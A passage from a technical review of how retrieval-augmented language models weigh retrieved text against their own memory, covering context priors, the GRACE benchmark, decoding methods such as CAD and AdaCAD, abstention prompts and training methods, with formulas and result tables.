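Coverage is usually the hardest number to find. Milstead quotes John Lange, who argued in 1966 that it may be impossible to determine such probabilities for history, because an event may be the only one of its kind. Milstead responds by trying a reasonable range. If p is 0.9 and the coverage could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the probability after silence ranges from 0.88 down to 0.47. That range is too wide to settle whether the model should keep its answer, but it shows that the decision depends on learning more about the source. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* puts less weight on probabilities and judges arguments from silence by the arguer's perceived authority and the audience's willingness to accept the argument. That may describe how scholars settle such disputes, but the arguer's authority doesn't establish what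 a source would have included.

Coverage is easier to measure for a source that people use repeatedly. To test the register of electricians, for example, someone could take 100 electricians whose licences they have confirmed elsewhere and count how many the register lists. The sample has to resemble the case in question, since a register could list nearly all established electricians and still miss many new ones.

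The search query can also determine what is missing. A search for "renew library loans online" tends to return pages about renewing, while the exception may appear on a page about reservations. Sober discusses a similar example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which someone catches only large fish using a net with holes too big to hold small ones. The catch would have contained no small fish whether or not the lake did. Repeating the search in slightly different words is likely to miss the same pages.

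When an exception seems possible, a model can search for it directly, with a query such as "renew a reserved library book". If that search also finds nothing, the silence is stronger evidence against an exception, because the query would probably have found the rule if the library had published it. But a direct search may return another library's rule, which a careless reader would count as confirmation. The assumption that the source never states the fact when it is false would then no longer hold.

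Finally, a source may have a motive to omit something. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, whereas one who openly refuses to answer warns the listener. For example, a shopper thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a pan isn't dishwasher-safe, and the manufacturer's brochure doesn't mention dishwashers. The simple formula considers only the 10% chance that the manufacturer would admit the defect, so it wrongly lowers the probability, to 0.28. The fuller formula also considers the 90% chance that the manufacturer would advertise a dishwasher-safe pan (d = 0.9), and it raises the probability to 0.79.

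## When should a retrieved source override the model's own answer?

When a retrieved source contradicts what a model remembers, the model has to choose how to respond. If it remembers that a bridge opened in 1932 and retrieves a page that gives 1931, it can follow the page, keep its own answer or decline to answer. A page that omitted the date could only make the model more or less sure of 1932. Designers often set a rule for such conflicts in advance, such as always trusting the retrieved text. Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no single rule suits every deployment, because the right choice depends on the context prior, which is how often the answers in the retrieved text are right in that deployment.

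### When an answer is worth giving

Pham and Tran give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has a probability q of being right, then:

expected score = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive only if q is above 1/2, so the best policy is to give the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 1/2 and to abstain otherwise. The threshold depends on how answers are scored. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, as might suit a question about drug doses, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

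When a retrieved source and the model's own answer disagree on a question with one right answer, the source is right, the model is right, or neither is. The probability of each case depends on how often it occurs among the deployment's conflicts and how likely the evidence at hand would be in that case. Multiplying these two numbers for each case, then rescaling the three results to add up to 1, gives the probabilities.

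For the bridge, suppose that the text is right in 50% of conflicts, memory in 30% and neither in 20%. The model answers 1932 every time the question is repeated, and this consistency is twice as likely if memory is right as in either of the other cases. Doubling memory's weight gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and dividing by their total of 1.3 gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. Memory is now the most likely to be right, but its probability is still below 1/2, so the model should abstain.

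| Starting weights (text, memory, neither) | Evidence for memory | Text right | Memory right | Neither right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Twice as likely | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 | Abstain |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Five times as likely | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.09 | Answer 1932 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Five times as likely | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 | Answer 1931 |

The last two rows have the same evidence but opposite answers, and the model can't determine from the page or the question which row applies. That information has to come from experience with the deployment.

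### Why one rule cannot suit every deployment

A system that always follows the retrieved text scores 2π − 1, where π, the context prior, is the share of texts that are right. Its score ranges from −1, when every text is wrong, to 1, when every text is right. A system that always trusts a memory that is right 70% of the time scores 0.4 regardless of π. The two scores are equal at π = 0.7, so a designer who knows π can do better by following the text when π is above 0.7 and memory when it is below.

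Pham and Tran prove that every rule that ignores π scores along such a line, because its score averages its results on right and wrong texts, weighted by how common each is. The best possible scores across all values of π form the upper edge of these lines, a convex curve. A fixed rule can touch the curve, but it falls below it wherever another rule would do better.

The proof is short and the result is nearly obvious, since someone who knows the prior can always copy whichever rule is best for it. The result matters for a system that serves many deployments, or one that searches curated records at some times and web forums at others. Within one deployment, a fixed rule may still be best. For example, a company whose search covers only its own well-kept manuals may do best by always following them. The proof assumes that deployments differ only in how often the text is right, so that wrong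 texts look much the same everywhere.

### The size of a disagreement

AdaCAD adjusts to each conflict between the page and the model, but it still needs a prior about which is right. It gives the page more influence the more the page changes the model's predictions. Its measure of change is symmetric, so the value would stay the same if the predictions made with and without the page were swapped, even though the swap would change which source is right.

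Pham and Tran tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions paired with a false fact. The average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, was 0.345 when the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. In the 267 cases where the closed-book answer was right, AdaCAD gave wrong answers 69.7% of the time. An ordinary prompt that let the model use both sources lowered that rate to 19.9%, mostly because the model abstained instead of answering wrongly.

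The text was false in both groups, so this check compares cases where memory was right with cases where both sources were wrong. A more direct test would compare conflicts where the text was right with conflicts where memory was right. Symmetry alone doesn't settle the question either, because large disagreements could still be more common when one particular source is wrong.

Evidence helps decide between a retrieved document and the model's own answer only if it bears on one of them in particular. In ClashEval, for example, GPT-4o seems to have rejected an altered dose of 300 mg because of its rough knowledge of normal doses, which counts against the document's figure but not the model's own.

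### Removing one fact: the GRACE benchmark

Pham and Tran built GRACE to see how systems handle right, wrong and missing information. It takes questions about facts in the Wikidata database and changes only the facts supplied with each question. The table shows GRACE's four states for one of the questions, who wrote *The Double Helix*.

| State | Facts supplied about the author |
|---|---|
| Clean | James Watson |
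| Broken | None, because the researchers removed a fact that the answer needs |
| Wrong branch | Vladimir Lenin |
| Competing | James Watson and Vladimir Lenin |

The main tests used 675 questions in all four states. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero. Qwen3.5-35B got 43.4% right and 44.6% wrong from memory alone.

The broken state tests incompleteness, and the next table compares it with the wrong-branch state. CK-PLUG, TCR, CAD and AdaCAD ran only on Llama.

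| Method | Qwen, broken | Qwen, wrong branch | Llama, broken | Llama, wrong branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use only the text | 35.0 | −66.7 | 23.3 | −18.5 |
| Plain prompt, both sources allowed | 37.3 | −63.9 | 31.7 | −19.1 |
| FaithfulRAG | 37.9 | −74.1 | 25.2 | −66.4 |
| TruthfulRAG | 32.6 | −70.7 | 26.5 | −58.1 |
| Self-Route | 34.8 | −60.7 | 35.9 | −57.8 |
| InstructRAG | 38.7 | −58.7 | 30.7 | −46.4 |
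| USC (picks the most consistent of several answers) | 45.9 | −56.9 | 30.7 | −35.6 |
| CK-PLUG | | | 19.0 | −41.3 |
| TCR | | | 24.7 | −41.5 |
| CAD | | | 35.6 | −45.5 |
| AdaCAD | | | 37.3 | −61.5 |
| Astute RAG (memory first) | 24.6 | −8.4 | 11.3 | −8.9 |
| GenRead (ignores the text) | 1.0 | −1.5 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 44.1 | 17.9 | 37.6 | −4.1 |

A false fact in the retrieved text does far more damage than a missing one, and the methods rank differently in the two cases. AdaCAD is among the worst methods when the text is false but nearly the best of the Llama methods when a fact is missing. The new system is the only one with a positive score on false facts. When a fact is missing, it is slightly behind USC with Qwen and barely ahead of AdaCAD with Llama, but these two differences are too small to mean much with 675 questions.

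In one row, Qwen was told to use only the broken facts and scored 35.0, which means at least 35% of its answers were right. It should have abstained every time and scored 0, because the broken facts are supposed to contain no answer. Either the model answered from memory despite its instructions, or it could still work out the answer from the remaining facts. If it could often work out the answer, the broken state is an easier test than its definition suggests.

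Results from the broken state also show suppression. With the plain prompt and incomplete facts, Qwen correctly answered only 66.2% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory, and abstained on 31.4%. Llama correctly answered 68.3% and abstained on 26.0%. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to use what they had learned, as EchoQA's did, so this looks like the same effect in a 2026 model. In a multiple-choice version of GRACE, several deployed designs lost fewer known answers. With the answer's fact removed, ordinary RAG chose "insufficient information" on 12% of the questions its model could answer from memory, and GraphRAG, which organises text into a graph, did so on 21%.

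### A system with an adjustable prior

Pham and Tran's system first prompts the model to write short notes from its own knowledge. A note can confirm a supplied fact, contradict it, add something, or connect the facts to the question. The model writes notes six times, and the system counts how often each one appears. For a question about the biologist Richard Dawkins, the correct note that Niko Tinbergen was his doctoral adviser appeared in all six runs, while a false note about Tinbergen's own adviser appeared once. But a note that appears every time can still be false, and in another case the model gave the wrong adviser for Dawkins in all six runs.

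A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, and the system turns that estimate into a phrase such as "I believe". The system is designed to overstate its confidence in useful notes. A useful note with an even chance of being true gets a stated confidence of 0.67, because the designers weighted the benefit of a true and useful note at twice the harm of a false one.

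The model then reads the question, the supplied facts and the notes, and writes an answer in two voices. For *The Double Helix*, it attributed one answer to the provided information, Lenin, and another to its own knowledge, James Watson. When the user needs a single answer, a separate program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate is right. It learned to do so on data with a context prior of 0.25. The operator sets the prior for the actual deployment, and the selector adjusts every answer that came from the text:

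new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prior ÷ odds of the old prior)

A prior of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3, and a prior of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, nine times as high. If the operator raises the prior from 0.25 to 0.75, the probability of a text answer therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Lowering the prior to 0.1 instead would reduce that probability from 0.5 to 0.25. The system gives the most probable candidate if that candidate's probability exceeds 1/2.

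The design follows the theory only in part. In a conflict, more trust in the text should mean less trust in memory, but the selector leaves the probabilities of remembered answers unchanged. The prompt for the two-voiced answer also includes the claim that retrieved facts are usually right, which is the kind of fixed rule the paper argues against. The prior of 0.25 comes from one GRACE context in four being clean, but the paper defines the prior only over texts that give an answer, so the broken contexts should not count towards it.

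### How well the system works

Over all four states, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, against 29.4 for USC, the best other method. With Llama, it scored 35.0, against 27.5 for the plain prompt. The Qwen lead comes entirely from the wrong-branch state, where the retrieved facts are false and the system was 74.8 points ahead of USC. It was behind USC in the other three states, by 7.3 points on clean facts, 1.8 on broken ones and 2.2 on competing ones. The overall score is therefore good evidence that the system handles errors well, but not that it handles omissions well.

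The theory's main prediction holds on GRACE. When the researchers mixed clean and false contexts in different proportions and set the prior to the true share of clean contexts, the Qwen system beat the best fixed method by 25.7 points at 10% clean and by 21.3 at 50%. The lead shrank to an insignificant 1.5 points at 99%, where following the text is already close to ideal.

Two-voiced answers look more promising than single answers for incomplete sources. In the broken state, the right answer appeared somewhere in the Qwen system's output 78.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the plain prompt. However, a longer answer has more chances to include the right name, and nobody tested whether readers can pick it out. The benefit also depended on the subject. With a missing fact, the Qwen system scored 21.1 points higher than the plain prompt on geography, where facts such as borders and capitals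 rarely change. On questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns them, it scored 3.6 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Pham and Tran developed the system on GRACE questions, so its results on outside data matter more. They stopped changing the system and wrote down their predictions before running two such tests. The first was ClashEval, in which 89% of the documents contained a deliberate error. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5, about level with Astute RAG (−22.2) and 13 to 33 points ahead of the ten other methods. With Llama, it scored −29.1 and beat most methods, but was clearly worse than GenRead, which scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of the questions.

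All of these scores are negative, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten every method. A system with accurate probabilities would never average below zero, because it would abstain whenever an answer was more likely wrong than right. With Llama, the selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right only 18% of the time. It was trained on database facts and could not judge prose reliably. Setting the prior to its true value barely reduced the error, because the estimates being adjusted were bad.

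The second test had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, and the search found the relevant statute for only about 30% of them. Qwen could not reliably fill the gap from memory, since its closed-book answers were right 33.1% of the time and wrong 60.5%. The system scored 2.0, against 11.4 for the plain prompt. It gave about as many wrong answers (18.0% against 17.6%) but fewer right ones (20.0% against 29.0%), so discounting the retrieved text lost right answers without reducing errors. Raising the prior to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8. The Llama run was uninformative because its plain prompt never produced an answer that began with yes or no.

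### Relying on the model's confidence

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, take a different approach. They want a model to weigh its confidence in its own answer against its confidence in the text, and to be right whether or not the text is. They call this situated faithfulness and measure it by giving the model each question twice, once with a correct text and once with an incorrect one:

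situated faithfulness = (accuracy with correct texts + accuracy with incorrect texts) ÷ 2

A model can in principle reach 100% accuracy with correct texts. The paper assumes that it can do no better than its closed-book accuracy with incorrect texts, since they don't help it answer. The upper limit on overall accuracy is therefore halfway between its closed-book accuracy and 100%. A model that always follows the text scores about 50%.

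The tests covered six sets of questions. One used real Reddit posts with factual mistakes, and most of the other incorrect texts came from a language model. The table shows the average scores, and its last column gives the best method that needed no extra training.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Upper limit | Ordinary use of the text | Best untrained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 85.4% | 53.9% | 78.1% |
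| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 79.5% | 51.7% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.4% | 73.7% | 51.0% | 58.7% |

When an ordinary prompt told the three models to use the document, they did little better than if they had followed it blindly. The two GPT models did best when they were asked to reason about which source to believe. In one version, the model first gave its own answer and the text's answer separately, then examined the grounds for each. Llama did better with a simple rule that kept the model's own answer if its confidence passed a threshold and otherwise followed the text. Training Llama to prefer good reasoning about the two sources raised its score to 62.4%.

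A similar rule based on confidence in the text's answer worked less well for all three models. GPT-4o mini, for instance, scored 53.2% with this rule and 66.9% with the rule based on confidence in its own answer. This suggests that omissions are hard to detect using only the text, because a misleading passage can support its answer as clearly as a good one.

The metric gives equal weight to accuracy with correct texts and accuracy with incorrect ones, which amounts to assuming that half of all texts are wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, having GPT-4o mini reason about both sources lowered its accuracy with correct texts from 96.0% to 92.3% but raised it with incorrect ones from 12.3% to 71.3%. Overall accuracy is therefore much higher if half the texts are wrong, but lower if more than about 94% are right. On FreshQA, where many answers change over time, the same method lowers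 overall accuracy once more than about 77% of texts are right. The metric also gives no credit for abstaining, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer.

When a retrieved text conflicts with the model's own answer, the model should keep its answer only if its confidence in that answer exceeds the context prior π, the probability that the text is right. To see why, let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and suppose that errors in the text and in the model's memory are independent. The probability that only the model is right is then p(1 − π), and the probability that only the text is right is π(1 − p). The first is larger exactly when p is greater than π. If 90% of texts are right, for example, the model should follow the text when its confidence is 70% but keep its own answer when its confidence is 95%.

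The more likely of two conflicting answers may still probably be wrong. If half the retrieved texts are right and the model is 55% sure of its own answer, that answer is the better one, but when the two conflict it is right only about 38% of the time, so the model should abstain. This estimate assumes that errors in the model and the text are independent, which will often be false. Both tend to contain errors about obscure subjects, and a model may have learned its answer from the same page it later retrieves.

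### When the text is true but incomplete

Both approaches judge a text by the answer a reader would take from it. Suppose someone asks the library assistant whether they can renew a book that another reader has reserved. The leaflet implies they can, so it counts as a wrong context even though each of its sentences is true. A source that contains no errors can therefore have a low context prior.

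A source can be accurate on average but wrong for the question at hand. Suppose a library leaflet gives the rule for ordinary loans but omits the exception for reserved books. If 960 of 1,000 questions concern ordinary loans and 40 concern reserved books, the leaflet gives the right answer 96% of the time. A model that is 90% sure of the exception would follow the leaflet because 90% is below 96%, and would get all 40 reserved-book questions wrong. The model should lower its estimate of the leaflet's accuracy when a question mentions reserved books, but it can't if the operator uses one number for the whole deployment.

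The approaches in GRACE and in Huang and colleagues' work haven't been tested on sources that state a true rule but leave out an exception. GRACE's misleading contexts all contain a false fact, and Huang and colleagues mostly used texts with false statements.

When a retrieved text doesn't contain an answer, as with the page about the Eiffel Tower, the calculation doesn't use the context prior. Huang and colleagues exclude such texts by assuming that every text contains an answer. Under the scoring used here, the model should answer from memory if it is more than 50% sure of its answer after accounting for what the omission implies.

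The theory is harder to apply when a step is missing. Neither the invitation to Tallinn nor the model's memory can answer the currency question alone, so there are no rival answers to choose between. Pham and Tran's system uses bridging notes to address this gap. On GRACE, the closed-book and text-only answers both failed in 37.9% of the Qwen cases across all four states. The full system got only about a fifth of these right, similar to USC, but gave roughly half as many wrong answers as USC did.

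Sometimes neither source has the answer, and the model should abstain. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested this with features added to the video game Minecraft after the date of the search collection. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages listed only older materials, and one model answered that the item does not exist and so provides 0 points. It had treated an old list as a complete and current one. (The answer is 4.)

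A single retrieval of five passages made models admit ignorance more often in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting them request up to two more rounds of passages made them admit it less often in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% against 69.3%). More searching thus led models to answer questions whose answers were not in the collection. The "neither" weight in the calculation is easy to forget when a prompt is full of relevant passages.

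### Estimating the context prior

The most reliable way to estimate the prior is to check a sample. An operator could take 100 real questions for which the retrieved text stated or implied an answer, and look up the correct answers. If the text was right 90 times, the prior is about 0.9, give or take 0.06. A text that was true but implied a wrong answer should count as a failure.

The operator should also record how often the text is right when it conflicts with the model's memory, because this share is usually lower than the text's overall accuracy. Suppose the text is right on 90% of questions and memory on 60%, independently. In 1,000 questions, only the text is right in 360, only memory in 60, and neither in 40. If the two sources disagree whenever both are wrong, the text is right in 78% of conflicts. With a better model that is right 80% of the time, the figure falls to 64%. The operator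 therefore has to measure this share again whenever the model changes. Pham and Tran cite an experiment with a commercial search engine, from the paper that introduced Astute RAG, in which the model was right in 47.4% of conflicts, so the text was right in at most 52.6%.

Without a sample, operators have to guess the prior. Pham and Tran suggest 0.25 for unverified texts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. Some designers set values by type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.40 for user posts, but presents these numbers as assumptions. A rough guess may be good enough. Under the simple rule above, an error in the prior changes the model's choice only when the model's confidence lies between the guess and the true value. On the full GRACE mixture,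 the Qwen system's score varied only from 43.4 to 45.3 for priors between 0.1 and 0.5.

Whether a source should override the model's answer also depends on the type of fact. On questions about organisations, discounting the text lowered the Qwen system's score by 16.1 points when the supplied facts were right, probably because the model had learned the names of former office-holders. For facts that change often, an operator could keep a higher prior that the source is right.

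Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability without anyone checking the answers. Their method puts a set of factual questions to each source separately and takes a vote on the answer to each question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answer. The method then repeats the vote with more weight on reliable sources, until the estimates settle. Questions a source doesn't answer don't affect its reliability, so a source that answers 40 of 100 questions and matches the vote on 36 gets 0.9. This estimate fits the definition of the context prior and keeps reliability separate from coverage.

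Voting works only if sources contain different mistakes. If nine library guides state the renewal rule but omit the exception for reserved books, the method will rate all nine as reliable because they agree, and they will outvote the one guide that includes the exception. An operator who suspects shared omissions has to check some answers against something other than the sources, such as the library's own system.

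## Which methods improve the weighing of text against memory?

Researchers have tried to improve how a model weighs retrieved text against its memory by changing the prompt, the way the model chooses each word, the steps around the model, its training, or the decision to search again. They developed most of these methods to deal with false text. They also tested abstention prompts, Astute RAG, Knowledgeable-R1 and the two methods that search again on text that lacked the answer or was only partly relevant. They tested comparison prompts and decoding methods mostly on text that was either false or complete.

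### Having the model state both answers

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a five-step prompt. The model writes down the answer that the text implies, gives its own answer and compares the two. If they conflict, it identifies the premise responsible and checks it against established history or science. It then gives a final answer. EchoQA's "Speak Out Loud" prompt also had models write down what they knew, but without the comparison.

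Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2,250 questions with the original text and with an altered version. On altered text, the five-step prompt raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simpler instruction to override the text when it conflicted with established facts achieved most of that gain, reaching 73.5%. But on the original text, the five-step prompt lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. At these rates, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the texts are misleading.

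The steps helped most when the text contained a swapped name, raising accuracy from 58.4% to 88.0%. They brought no clear gain when the alteration added distracting evidence (68.8% against 69.9%). The premise check was important, since removing it cut accuracy on altered text to 65.1%. But the library leaflet has no false premise to find, even if the model notices that its own answer differs from the leaflet's. The study did not test a case like this.

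Another weakness is that the model gives its own answer after seeing the text, which may already have influenced that answer. The final answer also may not depend on the written comparison. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that there was no conflict and that it would trust the text completely. Gemini's accuracy on altered text fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed. The five steps had raised the Claude models' accuracy by 2 to 5 points, but perhaps not because of the comparison.

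### Telling the model to abstain

Another method is to prompt the model to decline when the text isn't good enough. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" condition, none contained the answer, although the retriever had ranked them highly. In the "misleading" condition, one passage contained a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four contained no answer.

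When told to abstain if the text lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted answer. The table compares this instruction with four alternatives. The last column covers questions the model had answered correctly from sound passages under the plain abstention instruction.

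| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with sound passages | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the text is not enough | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with a closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check passages against a closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

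The last two methods have the model answer a second time without any passages. In one, the system abstains if a confident closed-book answer differs from the answer based on the text. In the other, a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the closed-book answer. Both methods withheld most of the misleading answers, but also many correct ones. This is partly because the model's memory was a poor standard of comparison here. Only 12.0% of closed-book answers were right on the questions in the misleading condition, so a model with better memory might withhold fewer correct answers.

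Setiawan's result for missing answers looks much better than that of the RINSE study, where small open models with a similar instruction answered at least 40% of the insufficient cases. Setiawan removed every passage known to contain the answer, whereas many RINSE cases lacked only one fact. Setiawan's output format also required the model to decide explicitly whether to answer or abstain.

The library leaflet is closer to the misleading condition, so telling the model to abstain when information is missing would probably not stop it from following the leaflet. Setiawan's test also doesn't reward a model for supplying what a text omits. It counts any answer in the missing and misleading conditions as a failure, even a correct one from memory.

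### Changing the probability of each word

Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible option. Decoding methods adjust these probabilities without retraining the model.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, or CAD, to make models pay more attention to the text. They gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and it still answered that Argentina had won twice. CAD calculates the probabilities with and without the text, then boosts the tokens that the text makes more likely:

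adjusted weight = p(with text) × (p(with text) ÷ p(without text))^α

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. An α of 0 changes nothing, and a higher α gives the text more influence. On passages with swapped names, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time with an α of 1, up from 9.6% without the adjustment. This counted as an improvement because the test used the passage's answer as the correct one.

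The same formula can do harm when an omission makes the text misleading. Suppose someone asks whether they can renew a reserved book online. Without the leaflet, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. After reading the leaflet, it gives "no" 0.6 and "yes" 0.4, so its most likely answer is still correct. With α at 1, the adjusted weights are:

- "no": 0.6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 0.4
- "yes": 0.4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.6

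"Yes" now has a probability of 0.8. CAD has amplified the leaflet's effect on the model and made the wrong answer the most likely one.

A page that contains no answer could cause a similar problem. If the Eiffel Tower page makes the model more likely to reply "I don't know" when asked for the opening date, CAD will make that reply more likely still. But this doesn't always hurt performance, since CAD did slightly better than a plain prompt on GRACE when a fact was missing.

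*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) varies α from token to token, setting it to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the text. This divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the library example, α would be about 0.09, and the probability of "yes" would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44.

AdaCAD greatly reduced CAD's side effects in Llama 3 70B. When passages agreed with the model's memory, accuracy was 88.2% with ordinary decoding, 64.0% with CAD and 86.4% with AdaCAD. When passages contradicted its memory, the model gave the passage's answer 51.6% of the time with ordinary decoding, 79.6% with CAD and 62.8% with AdaCAD. AdaCAD can strengthen a passage's influence but not weaken it.

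Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show why that matters by writing these methods as one formula:

adjusted weight = p(without text)^(1 − τ) × p(with text)^τ

Here τ = 0 uses only memory, τ = 1 is ordinary decoding with the text, and values above 1 amplify the text's influence. CAD with α = 1 is equivalent to τ = 2. When the text was false and Llama 3 8B had the right answer in memory, its accuracy was 92% at τ = 0, 18% at τ = 0.75 and below 1% from τ = 1.25 upwards.

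ARR can adjust τ to favour either the text or the model's memory. It compares the model's highest token probability with the text to its highest without it. If the text makes the model more certain, ARR increases the text's influence. Otherwise, it shifts back towards memory. When the texts were false, ARR raised accuracy from 4.5% to 33.3% in Llama 3 8B and from 1.0% to 15.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. But on Natural Questions, where the passages were sound, Qwen's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

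Jiang and colleagues did not test their rule on texts with omissions. It might help with the Eiffel Tower page, which would probably leave the model less certain than it was from memory alone. But it could make errors more likely with a leaflet whose clear wording makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

CAD runs the model twice, which doubles the computation (*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, 2025). Decoding methods like CAD also need the model's probabilities, which companies that offer models over the internet often do not provide.

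### Adding the model's own passage to the results

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) designed Astute RAG for search results that are often unhelpful, and it needs only ordinary access to a model. In their sample of 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search, about 70% of the passages did not directly contain the answer.

The method has three stages:

1. The model writes a passage from memory about the question, or reports that it has no more reliable information.
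2. It reads this passage together with the retrieved ones, each labelled by source. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
3. It proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable, considering the sources, how many passages agree and how thorough they are.

Astute RAG outperformed earlier methods in tests with Gemini and Claude. In a worst-case test where every retrieved passage was unhelpful, it was the only retrieval method that matched or beat the model's accuracy without retrieval, so it seems to have largely avoided suppression there.

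Astute RAG has not helped on every model and test. In the Knowledgeable-R1 study described below, it did slightly worse than a plain prompt on Qwen2.5-7B, whether the text was false or partly relevant. A small model may not do the grouping and comparison well. On GRACE, Astute RAG was among the better methods with false facts but did worse than a plain prompt when a fact was missing.

Its first stage is well suited to the library leaflet, because a model that writes down what it knows about renewals may mention the exception for reserved books, which then sits beside the leaflet's general rule. The model writes this passage before it sees the results, so they can't influence it.

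But that order is a disadvantage when the text supplies one step in a chain of reasoning. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) explains, the model recalls its knowledge without access to any retrieved document. If the question is which currency to bring to a conference, nothing would lead the model to write about Estonia, because the conference's location, Tallinn, appears only in the text. With the five-step prompt, the model can recall facts related to the text, but the text may also mislead it. A system could have the model write one passage before reading and another afterwards, though neither study tested this.

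### Training the model to weigh the two

TCR, from *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The method gives the model three scores along with the question and text. The first measures whether the text is on the same topic as the question, the second whether the two are factually consistent, and the third whether the model can answer without help.

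The first two scores come from a topic encoder and a factual encoder, which turn sentences into lists of numbers. Both were trained on facts from Wikidata, each paired with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement. The topic encoder learned to place the paraphrase and the contradiction close to the original fact, while the factual encoder learned to place only the paraphrase there. Small networks then turn the three scores into extra input for the model. In total, the method adds 0.3% more parameters.

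The third score strongly predicted whether the model would follow the text. The model replaced its own answer with the text's about 42% of the time when the score was below 0.3, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting the model's memory when the score is above 0.7. If the score were an accurate probability, that threshold would suit a deployment in which about 70% of texts are right, but not one with much better or worse sources.

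Given a single Google result as the text, Llama 3 8B answered 54.8% of Natural Questions correctly with TCR and 51.2% with Astute RAG. TCR's abstract reports that misleading text overrides a correct answer 29.3 points less often with the method, but in the results table that measure rises from 19.5 to 61.9 for the same model, under a heading that marks lower values as better. The heading may be wrong, but the size of the change doesn't match the abstract either way.

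The factual score measures contradictions, so it is unlikely to detect an omission. The library leaflet would probably score high on both topic and consistency. The tests included irrelevant passages but did not separately cover true text that left out an exception or a step. On GRACE, TCR did worse than a plain prompt when a fact was missing.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which trains the model through reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward depends on whether the answer matches the reference answer.

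Ordinary training of this kind can fail when the retrieved text is misleading. Suppose the model answers a question four times with a false passage and is wrong each time. All four answers earn the same reward, so training has no better answer to reinforce. Knowledgeable-R1 also has the model answer four times without the passage. If three of those answers are right, the average reward across all eight is 3/8, and those three score above it. Training then makes the model more likely to give them even when the passage is present. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory. Otherwise, the model might stop using its memory, since retrieved text helps more often than not.

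The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions it had answered correctly without text.

| Text | Plain prompt | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (multi-step questions) | 85.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| False (multi-step questions) | 32.5% | 57.6% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant (pharmacy exam) | 83.6% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Partly relevant (HotpotQA) | 48.8% | 66.5% | 78.5% |
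| Partly relevant (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 41.2% | 55.4% | 66.7% |
| Partly relevant (MuSiQue) | 20.8% | 45.3% | 67.0% |

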